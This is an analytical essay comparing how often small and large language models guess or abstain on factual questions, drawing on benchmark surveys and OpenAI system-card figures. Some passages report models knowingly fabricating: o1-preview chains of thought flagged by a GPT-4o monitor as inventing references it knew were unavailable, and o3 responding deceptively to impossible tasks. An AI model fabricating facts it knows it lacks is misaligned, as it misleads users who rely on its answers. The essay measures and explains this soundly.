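The easiest comparison is between two small models from the same company, one with reasoning training and one without. Their sizes are roughly equal if the company uses "small" consistently. The models may still differ in pretraining text, release date and chat training, any of which could change the error rate. Finding out whether a difference is specific to small models also requires comparing a pair of large ones.

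Training two models of different sizes with the same recipe comes closer to isolating the effect of size. But if both are reasoning models, the result holds only for models with reasoning training. The recipe may also affect the two models differently. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a small model solves fewer problems, so it receives different rewards from the same exercises. Developers also often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the two differ in training data as well as size.

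Testing one base model before and after reasoning training keeps the parameter count and pretraining text fixed, so the comparison measures the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that data, rewards and optimization methods often change together, so a label such as "reinforcement learning only" describes a training recipe without identifying which part of it caused the effect. The result also depends on which "before" model is used. A raw base model has had no chat training and may rarely say "I don't know", while the chat version has had training that the reasoning version may have skipped.

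Some models let users switch reasoning on and off. Both modes use the same parameters, which store the same facts, so any difference between the modes comes from how the model uses those facts. But the model has been through reasoning training whichever mode it is in. If that training made it more likely to guess in both modes, comparing them would not reveal the effect.

A model may also do better with reasoning on only because it had more practice in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", either written once or repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Both versions ran with reasoning on and neither had useful content, so any difference between them had to come from the extra computation. Longer reasoning can also change whether a model answers at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not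 Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) identifies this as the main source of changes in hallucination. A comparison of the two modes should therefore report both accuracy and guess share.

The most direct test of the training explanation is to change only the reward while keeping model size fixed. Yu and colleagues call for randomly assigning different rewards to copies of one base model and repeating the training from several random starting points. The data, computing budget, optimization and evaluation would stay the same. If the copies that lose points for wrong answers guess less, the reward caused the difference. This experiment would show how a reward can affect guessing, but it would not reveal what reward OpenAI used for o4-mini. Testing whether the reward's effect depends on model size would also require running the experiment at two sizes.

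In their survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources for evidence that one specified change, under matched conditions, both improves reasoning and makes a model less factual. None of the sources established this. Most of the comparisons changed several things at once or did not measure both outcomes, so their failure to establish it does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

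### Rare facts, forced answers and announced penalties

Sorting questions by how rare the facts are shows where models differ. Moon, for example, took 50 questions from each tenth of a popularity ranking. Popularity is only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training text, which outsiders usually cannot count. The capacity explanation predicts the widest gap in accuracy on moderately rare facts. On facts that neither model has, accuracy is close to zero and the error rate nearly equals the guess share, so a difference in stored facts cannot directly explain a gap in error rates.

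Some tests use invented questions, which have no right answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about who received the Valewick Medal for the radio series "Hollow Protocol" in 2019, and any name counts as an error. Such questions may look artificial, however. A simple classifier that used only letter and word patterns separated the invented questions from the real ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore decline to answer because of the wording, without recognizing any gap in its knowledge.

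A forced-answer condition measures recall when abstaining isn't allowed. Koriat and Goldsmith compared it with free answering in people. In their earlier experiments, participants who would lose all their winnings for one wrong answer gave fewer right answers but became much more accurate, and a quarter of them made no errors. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe a procedure that combines both conditions with confidence ratings to estimate memory, self-monitoring and willingness to answer separately.

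The same method works on language models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and first made the models choose an answer, which gave a measure of their confidence. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. In one model they also raised or lowered confidence by altering its internal activity, and in the last phase they told the models how confident they had to be to answer. This separates a model's confidence from the rule it uses to decide whether to answer.

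The forced condition alone is useful for comparing a model before and after reasoning training. If forced accuracy stays the same but free answering produces more errors, the model probably now answers questions it would previously have declined. If forced accuracy falls, the model has lost facts or can no longer retrieve them. Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

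Announcing a penalty for wrong answers tests whether a model guesses because it acts as if there were none. In the rule OpenAI proposed, the version without a penalty tells the model to "make your best guess". *No Special K!* (2007) used announced penalties with people answering questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. If a model's guess share falls as the penalty rises, at least part of that share came from willingness to guess. If the share doesn't change, the model may be confident in its wrong answers, or it may be ignoring the penalty.

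Moon's results suggest that ignoring the required confidence is common in small models. In 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a prompt line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% when the required confidence was 75%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, though it should not have lowered it at all. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) likewise describes models that say they cannot answer questions they can answer.

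Guess shares are therefore comparable only when the models received the same instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, so their figures cannot be compared with those from a test without such an instruction. Even the same instructions may affect large and small models differently. In three of the families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the stated threshold when told how likely its answer was to be right. A small model may keep guessing under an announced penalty because it is worse at applying the rule, regardless of what its training rewarded.

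## How recall and guessing vary across models of different sizes

Public models rarely come in matched sets, but several researchers have tested dozens of them on the same questions. In all of these surveys, larger models recall more facts. Guessing doesn't follow a simple rule, because models of the same size can have guess shares near 0% or near 100%.

### Recall rises with the logarithm of size

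*Predictable Confabulations* asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automatic checker looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the work was to the topic.

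The prompt required a list without commentary, which left the models little room to abstain, so the test resembles a forced-answer condition. Human reviewers rated 288 of the references and found that the checker had accepted no invented works as real but had failed to confirm 17 real ones. The lead author co-founded the company behind the checker, so these figures exclude that author's ratings.

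The main result covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word and range in size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their average scores rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. Within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the gain was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Size accounted for 79% of the variation in scores among the dense models (R² = 0.79), and 71% among 28 models when mixture-of-experts models were included.

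Scores on single topics vary more than averages, and for these the researchers fitted a curve with two inputs:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in these scores, and the topic explains another 18%. The formula gives these scores for three sizes of model:

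| Published works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

By this formula, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 helps as much as multiplying the number of published works by 1,600. A larger literature also contains more separate papers to remember, so this comparison doesn't show that repetition matters little. Citations are a better measure of repetition, since each one repeats a paper's title and authors. The real papers recalled by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers.

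Even very large models do badly on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. The paper estimates that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although its published coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than any model tested, so they mainly show how slowly scores on rare topics improve with size.

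The smallest models had learned the format of a reference but could recall few real ones, so they mostly made references up. The checker could verify 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. The 236 references from Qwen3 8B had only 62 different first-author surnames, and an author called Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

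### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, uses factual recall to estimate the size of commercial models whose developers keep their parameter counts secret. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. A first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, a third-tier one asks for the year Hunan Normal University opened, and a seventh-tier one asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into.

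Six models of increasing size determine the tiers. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. Bojie Li then fitted a line to the results of 93 open models, whose parameter counts are public and run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy, so a model's unknown size can be estimated from its accuracy. For example, Mistral Large answered 56.2% of questions correctly, which corresponds to 103 billion parameters, while its actual size is 123 billion. Bojie Li tested the method by leaving out each model in turn and estimating its size from the equation fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two.

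On this line, size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy, but the selection of questions and models raised that figure. Bojie Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because one of the six models had answered correctly and a larger one had not. This removed faulty questions, but also some real cases in which a smaller model knows something a larger one doesn't. The set of 93 models also excludes some that refuse unusually often. In a related analysis of 100 open models, size accounted for 81% of the variation. On SimpleQA, whose makers did not sort questions by the size of the model that could answer them, the figure is 90%, though for only ten models.

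The first version of the paper, from April 2026, took points off for wrong answers. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) criticized its scoring in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and the revised paper acknowledges that the scoring method it described was not the one it used. One method put GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters and the other at 1.5 trillion. The revision counts only correct answers. Its estimates for single commercial models are still rough, with a 90% range from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, but the general relationship between size and recall hardly depends on the scoring.

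Refusals count as misses under this scoring, so a model that often declines to answer can look smaller than it is. Hermes 3, a further-trained version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answered 46% correctly, which corresponds to 22 billion parameters on the line. It declined more than half of the questions in the fourth tier. In *Predictable Confabulations*, where models could hardly decline, a Hermes version of the same Llama model recalled less-cited papers than the original did, with a median of 589 citations compared with 806. Hermes 3 probably still had the facts in its parameters, and later training had changed how often it stated them.

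Bojie Li also tested whether newer models hold more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand more reasoning, it rose by about 2 points a month. This is some of the best evidence for the capacity explanation, because developers have made small models reason much better without finding comparable ways to make them remember more.

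### The facts that separate small models from large ones

Under the capacity explanation, size should matter most for moderately rare facts, and the tiers show this pattern. A tenfold increase in size adds 7 percentage points in the first tier, 28 in the third, 30 in the fourth, 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. Part of the pattern follows from the design, because Bojie Li defined the tiers by which models could answer the questions. Still, a test made up of very easy or very obscure questions would make small and large models look more alike than they are.

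The fame of a person or place is only a rough guide to how rare a particular fact about it is. Among the 345 computer scientists in the test, the models recognized an average of 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. But every model recognized Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations. This is probably because many other documents mention him in connection with FlashAttention, a widely used piece of software. The models were about half as likely to recognize researchers with common East Asian names as those with distinctive names.

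The gap between names and dates is more relevant to questions about people. For prominent institutions and places, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. Similarly, a small model could recall many facts about a politician but not their birthday.

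Gaps in recall are risky because the model can still identify the subject and the kind of answer required. Between 37% and 47% of replies to questions about years were wrong, compared with less than 1% for capitals. Capitals are easier, but it also matters that almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year.

Bojie Li compared pairs of models on rare facts that both got wrong. Models that share most of their parameters gave the same wrong answer in 30% to 55% of these cases, while independently trained models almost never did. The wrong answer must therefore depend on something in the parameters rather than on chance alone. It need not reflect a firm false belief. The test always took the model's most likely answer, so even a slight preference for one year over another would show up every time.

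### Guess share follows the family more than the size

The same survey reports wrong answers for each tier, so guess shares can be calculated. The table compares Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 model families, in versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The last column averages the three hardest tiers.

| Model | Accuracy, all tiers | Error rate, tier 3 | Guess share, tier 3 | Guess share, tiers 5 to 7 |
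|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 42% | 48% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 23% | 33% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 12% | 24% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 4% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 89% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 36% | 100% | 99% |

Accuracy rises with size in both the Llama and Gemma families, and the two are close at similar sizes. But their guess shares differ widely on the hardest questions, where the smallest Llama model declined nearly everything it didn't know and every Gemma model answered nearly everything. Gemma's guess share didn't visibly change over a 27-fold increase in size. None of the eight models wrote out a chain of thought, so the Gemma results also show that a model can guess almost every time without one.

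Gemma's error rate still fell as model size increased, from 89% to 36% in the third tier, because the larger models recalled more of the answers. This is the simplest case of the capacity explanation, since a model that always answers makes an error whenever it lacks the fact.

In the Llama family, size may also affect guessing. In the third tier, the guess share fell from 48% in the smallest model to 21% in the largest. OpenAI's argument about partial knowledge would explain why this happens there and not in the hardest tiers. A small Llama model may have learned fragments of a moderately rare fact and produce a wrong answer from them, but decline a question about an obscure river because it has learned nothing about it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one family and the figures are rounded.

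Other developers fall between these extremes. Anthropic's Claude models had an average guess share of 11% on the hardest tiers, ranging from 3% to 28% across versions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats guess share as a kind of signature of the developer, which seems fair, though developers can change it from one generation to the next.

Know2Guess, the test that includes invented prizes and programmes, gives a similar result. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that some abstained on only 11% of the questions that called for abstention and others on 100%. Differences in size can't explain such a wide range. The wording may have revealed which questions were invented, though, so the top score doesn't prove that a model reliably abstains when it lacks the answer.

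### AA-Omniscience and the models that decline to answer

Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure both knowledge and guessing. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question requires the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct.

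The models have no web search. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model grades the replies. Besides accuracy and guess share, Jackson and colleagues report an overall index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, as in OpenAI's proposed rule with a 50% threshold. An abstention scores zero.

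At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. The table shows the results for four of the models. The error rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Guess share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |

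Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main lines of models, although the company does not publish its parameter count. It gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to "high", but also less than half as many wrong ones, because it declined most of the questions it could not answer correctly. If it had guessed as often as GPT-5 when it lacked the answer, its error rate would have been 68% instead of 22%.

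Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, because it combined fairly high accuracy with a moderate guess share. Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy and guessed less. According to Jackson and colleagues, Elon Musk put Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, which fits the general link between size and knowledge. Its guess share was still more than twice Haiku's.

Among open models, whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower guess shares. Llama 3.1 405B had a guess share of 51%, one of the lowest at launch, and a better index score than larger versions of Kimi K2. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 did better on the index than other models of its size and some larger ones. In Bojie Li's survey, it had a guess share of about 5% on the hardest tiers, so its advantage probably comes more from declining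 to answer than from knowing more.

By September 2026, very small models had the lowest guess shares. Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at 1% with its reasoning switched off. G9v3-3B came next with 12%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list, at 67%.

A guess share of 1% means that the model answered at most about one question in a hundred incorrectly, but it doesn't measure how many the model answered correctly. A model that answered 60 of the 6,000 questions correctly and declined nearly all the others could have the same guess share as one that answered 3,000 correctly. Accuracy depends strongly on size in the other surveys, so a model with a billion parameters probably answered very few of these questions correctly.

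In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, producing *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. On this version, two of Google's most capable models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest guess shares, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters if its name is accurate, is third lowest at 8%. A low guess share is evidently possible for both small and large models. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%.

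Guess share alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a program that replies "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score of 0%. It would also have ranked fourth out of 36 on the overall index at launch, with a score of zero. However, every model tested at launch attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### Differences that a survey cannot hold fixed

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Llama models recalled more than their size predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. Scores for models with the same number of parameters differed by up to 0.23, about as much as a tenfold increase in size adds. Differences in training text are a likely reason, but the researchers had no access to that text. They also point out that newer generations of models tend to be both larger and trained on better data, so some of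 the apparent benefit of size may come from the data.

Comparing models within a family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even the four Llama models in the table above come from two releases. Still, it is hard to doubt that size improves recall, because the results agree across families and controlled experiments with invented biographies found the same effect. The amount of improvement between any two commercial models is much less certain.

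Guess shares are also hard to compare because each model's share covers a different set of questions. GPT-5 missed 61% of AA-Omniscience questions and Haiku missed 84%, so Haiku's share includes many easier questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. The same problem affects comparisons between the smallest and largest Llama models, because the largest model's few misses in the third tier are probably that tier's hardest questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models missed in a forced-answer test.

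The surveys also mix models with and without reasoning training, and they don't record how each developer rewarded guesses and admissions of ignorance. The low guess shares of Haiku and the small Llama models show that small models don't have to fabricate whenever they lack a fact, but they can't explain why o4-mini did.

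## OpenAI's small models with and without reasoning training

OpenAI's test results are more direct evidence about o4-mini than the surveys are. Between December 2024 and August 2025, the company tested small models with and without reasoning training on the same two sets of questions, PersonQA and SimpleQA. The early small reasoning models made fewer errors than the small model without reasoning training. The error rate on PersonQA then rose sharply with o4-mini. On SimpleQA, the error rate of o4-mini's successor was almost two thirds lower than o4-mini's.

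### Results from five cards

The table covers OpenAI's cards for o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, and gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The o3-mini figures come from the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (2025), and the last two groups come from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An asterisk marks a model without reasoning training, and a dash means the card's section on hallucinations has no figure for that test. The guess shares can be off by a point or two because of rounding.

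| Card | Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error rate | SimpleQA guess share | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA error rate | PersonQA guess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Dec 2024 | GPT-4o* | 38% | 61% | 98% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| | GPT-4o-mini* | 9% | 90% | 99% | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| | o1-preview | 42% | 44% | 76% | 55% | 23% | 51% |
| | o1 | 47% | 44% | 83% | 55% | 20% | 44% |
| | o1-mini | 7% | 60% | 65% | 20% | 27% | 34% |
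| o3-mini, Jan 2025 | o3-mini | – | – | – | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | o1 | 47% | 44% | 83% | 47% | 16% | 30% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 59% | 33% | 80% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 36% | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | GPT-4o* | 44% | 52% | 93% | – | – | – |
| | gpt-5-main* | 46% | 47% | 87% | – | – | – |
| | o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% | – | – | – |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | – | – | – |
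| | gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 89% | – | – | – |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 33% | – | – | – |
| | gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 35% | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss, Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 78% | 94% | 30% | 49% | 70% |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 91% | 98% | 16% | 53% | 63% |
| | o4-mini | 23% | 75% | 98% | 36% | 36% | 56% |

These calculations treat the published error rates as shares of all questions, and later publications support this assumption. The gpt-oss card defines the hallucination rate based on whether the model answered the question incorrectly. In September 2025, OpenAI listed an abstention rate for two of the models on SimpleQA, and for each, accuracy, errors and abstentions added up to 100%.

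### The first small reasoning models guessed less

The o1 card gives results for a large and a small model without reasoning training (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and a large and a small model with it (o1 and o1-mini). On PersonQA, the error rate was 30% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, and 52% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for o1-mini. The reasoning models also had lower error rates on SimpleQA at both sizes.

o1-mini did not make fewer errors because it knew more. It got 20% of the PersonQA questions right, compared with 28% for GPT-4o-mini. But its guess share was 34% instead of 73%. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-4o-mini, it would have been wrong on about 59% of the questions. o3-mini went further in the same direction, with a guess share of 19% and an error rate of 15%, the lowest on PersonQA in the table.

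If reasoning training always encouraged guessing, o1-mini and o3-mini should have done worse than GPT-4o-mini. They did not, which is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the training explanation, though the models are not matched pairs. OpenAI has not disclosed their base models or parameter counts. It described o1-mini and o3-mini as fast models that are especially good at coding, so they may have learned from a different mix of text than GPT-4o-mini.

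A low guess share can also come from declining questions almost at random. On SimpleQA, o1-mini declined about a third of the questions, but only about one in ten of the answers it gave was right, hardly better than GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini had skipped a random third of the questions, it would have answered about 6% of all questions correctly, compared with o1-mini's 7%. On PersonQA, the models were better at declining questions they would have got wrong. GPT-4o-mini was right in 35% of the answers it gave, o1-mini in 42% and o3-mini in 59%.

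o3-mini's caution did not extend to SimpleQA. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it answered 15% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 80.3% incorrectly, which is a guess share of 94%. Futurism called the error rate "whopping". The same small reasoning model therefore guessed on nearly every SimpleQA question it could not answer and on fewer than one in five from PersonQA. One possible reason is that OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests for personal data, and a model might extend that habit to harmless questions about people. If so, part of the low guess share on PersonQA reflects privacy training and says little about whether the model recognizes what it doesn't know. The company has not explained the difference.

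To look for signs that a reasoning model knows when it is making something up, OpenAI used GPT-4o to read about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought and flag deceptive ones. In 43 cases the model had invented information and its reasoning suggested that it knew. Most involved requests for references that it could not look up. In one, the chain of thought suggested that the model could not find real references, but it listed papers anyway, including one on X-ray optics that OpenAI searched for and could not find. The count is a poor measure of how common this is, because the prompts were not mainly factual questions and the monitor can only catch what the model writes down. Still, in at least some fabrications the model is knowingly guessing rather than making a sincere mistake.

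### The rise in guessing with o3 and o4-mini

The guess share on PersonQA rose from one generation to the next at both sizes, from 30% in o1 to 80% in o3 and from 19% in o3-mini to 75% in o4-mini. Accuracy also rose, by 12 points for the large models and 14 for the small ones. If o4-mini had had the same guess share as o3-mini, it would have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly instead of 48%.

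The guess share rose by a similar amount in the large model, so o4-mini's small size probably isn't why it rose. OpenAI's explanation in April, that smaller models know less, fits the gap between o4-mini and o3, which had similar guess shares. It doesn't explain the much larger gap between o4-mini and o3-mini.

o4-mini had more knowledge of the people in PersonQA than o3-mini did, which might have encouraged some of its guessing. It may also have had more partial knowledge of them, and OpenAI argues that partial knowledge makes a model's limits harder to judge.

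o4-mini looks less unusual next to models without reasoning training. Its 48% error rate and 75% guess share are close to GPT-4o-mini's 52% and 73%. Large models without reasoning training can guess just as readily. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, GPT-4.5 got 78% of PersonQA right and 19% wrong, so its guess share was about 86%, higher than o3's. Its error rate was low because it got most answers right. o4-mini did badly compared with o1 and o3-mini, which declined to answer questions about people unusually often. The April figures may therefore show that the newer training failed to preserve this tendency to decline, not that reasoning training introduced a new tendency to guess.

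(The GPT-4.5 article credits GPT-4o with 28% accuracy and a 52% error rate. Those numbers belong to GPT-4o-mini. The o3-mini card invites the same mistake, since its text compares o3-mini with GPT-4o while the column is labelled 4o-mini. The o1 card settles the matter by listing both models.)

o4-mini's 48% error rate on PersonQA is uncertain. The gpt-oss card, published four months later, reported an error rate of 36%, with accuracy still at 36%. The guess share had dropped from 75% to 56%, below GPT-4o-mini's. OpenAI gave no reason for the change. It had warned in the April card that figures for models already in use come from their latest versions, so it may have updated o4-mini. If so, further training removed a quarter of the errors without noticeably changing what the model could recall. OpenAI may instead have changed the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the grading, in which case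 the 48% depended partly on how the test was run.

o1 changed as well. Its guess share on PersonQA was 44% in December and 30% in April, so the rise to o3's 80% is smaller if measured from the earlier figure. OpenAI also keeps a public page of test results, its Safety Evaluations Hub. In May 2025, eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025) reported PersonQA error rates there of 13% to 52%. The lowest is below every figure in the cards. Since PersonQA is private, outsiders can neither check these shifts nor work out a margin of error.

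### o4-mini and its successor

OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. Both are small reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The two models answered nearly the same number of questions correctly. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had attempted as many questions as o4-mini and still got 22% right, it would have been wrong on 77%.

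This difference must come from a more specific change than a shortage of facts or reasoning training in general, either in what the training rewarded or in some other part of how the model was made. The difference also shows that a model with o4-mini's level of knowledge doesn't have to guess whenever it has only part of an answer.

o4-mini's successor lost few correct answers by answering less often. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than its successor, 2 of them correctly and 49 incorrectly. If the two models know the same facts, the extra answers had about a 4% chance of being right. Under OpenAI's proposed scoring rule, they would be worth giving only if the required confidence were below 4%. Even the 2-point loss is doubtful, because o4-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20% in April to 24% in August.

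gpt-5-thinking-mini also chose fairly well which questions to decline. When it gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. That still leaves more than half of its answers wrong. It makes up facts less often than o4-mini, but a user who receives an answer to a hard question from it has good reason to check.

OpenAI says it focused on reducing hallucinations when the GPT-5 models rely on their own knowledge, but it doesn't describe how. It does describe related training for gpt-5-thinking, the large model. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as answering a question about a missing image or searching with a broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%.

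OpenAI's own account of the problem also resembles the training explanation. OpenAI warns that during reinforcement learning "models may learn to be overconfident", even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This warning is about deception in general, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happened with birthdays and prizes.

On SimpleQA, the new training reduced guessing much more in the small model than in the large one. The guess share fell from 99% in o4-mini to 33% in gpt-5-thinking-mini, but only from 100% in o3 to 89% in gpt-5-thinking. The large model may more often have partial knowledge that makes it more likely to guess, or OpenAI may have trained the two sizes differently. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

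As a result, the smallest GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, had a lower error rate (31% of all questions) than the largest, gpt-5-thinking (40%). But the large model also gave five times as many correct answers, so it isn't a worse source of facts. Of the answers each model gave, 74% of nano's were wrong, compared with 42% of gpt-5-thinking's. If nano had guessed as often as the large model when it didn't know the answer, it would have been wrong on about 79% of all questions.

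The effect of missing knowledge is easier to see when comparing mini and nano. Their guess shares are almost the same (33% and 35%), but nano's accuracy is half of mini's. Nano's error rate is 5 points higher, mainly because there were more questions it could not answer.

### What changes with size

The gpt-oss models are better for studying the effect of size because OpenAI disclosed their parameter counts. The larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that OpenAI trained on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, using reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3.

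On PersonQA, accuracy fell from 30% in the larger model to 16% in the smaller, and on SimpleQA from 17% to 7%. These drops of 14 and 10 points are close to the 12 points that Bojie Li's line for open models would predict from the difference in size. The guess share showed little relation to size, as it was slightly higher in the smaller model on SimpleQA and slightly lower on PersonQA.

This is about what the capacity explanation predicts when two models guess equally often. But the effect on error rates was modest. The smaller model has less than a fifth as many parameters, yet its error rate was only 4 points higher on PersonQA and 13 points higher on SimpleQA. This is partly because the larger model already missed 70% of the PersonQA questions and 83% of the SimpleQA ones, which left limited room for more errors.

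OpenAI used almost ten times as much computing time to train the larger model, so the smaller one may be less accurate because it had less training as well as less storage. OpenAI also stored over 90% of the models' parameters at about 4 bits each. In the experiments with invented biographies, rounding the parameters of already trained models to 4 bits more than halved the knowledge they held. OpenAI kept training its models with the rounding in place, which may have limited the loss, but the rounding still makes comparisons with other models of the same size less reliable.

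OpenAI explained the gpt-oss results much as it had explained o4-mini's. It expected both gpt-oss models to do worse than o4-mini because smaller models have less knowledge than "larger frontier models". That wording suggests that o4-mini has more than 117 billion parameters, although OpenAI has not published a figure. o4-mini may be small only compared with the largest commercial models.

The two gpt-oss models differ much less in reasoning ability than in recall. At the highest reasoning setting, the smaller model solved 92% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the larger one solved 96%. On SimpleQA, the smaller model gave only two fifths as many correct answers as the larger one. A small model can evidently be nearly as good at mathematics as a large one while remaining far behind on facts, so a small reasoning model's success on hard problems is not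 good evidence of its factual reliability.

Longer reasoning does not close the gap. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test programs and results, lists o4-mini's accuracy at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose from 73.6% at low effort to 81.3% at high effort. On SimpleQA, it was 20.2% at low and medium effort and 19.3% at high effort. These figures cover only accuracy, so more effort could still have changed how often the model declined to answer. OpenAI began showing performance as a curve over reasoning effort in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models Sol, Terra and Luna. Curves for both accuracy and abstention would be more useful for this question than a single score.

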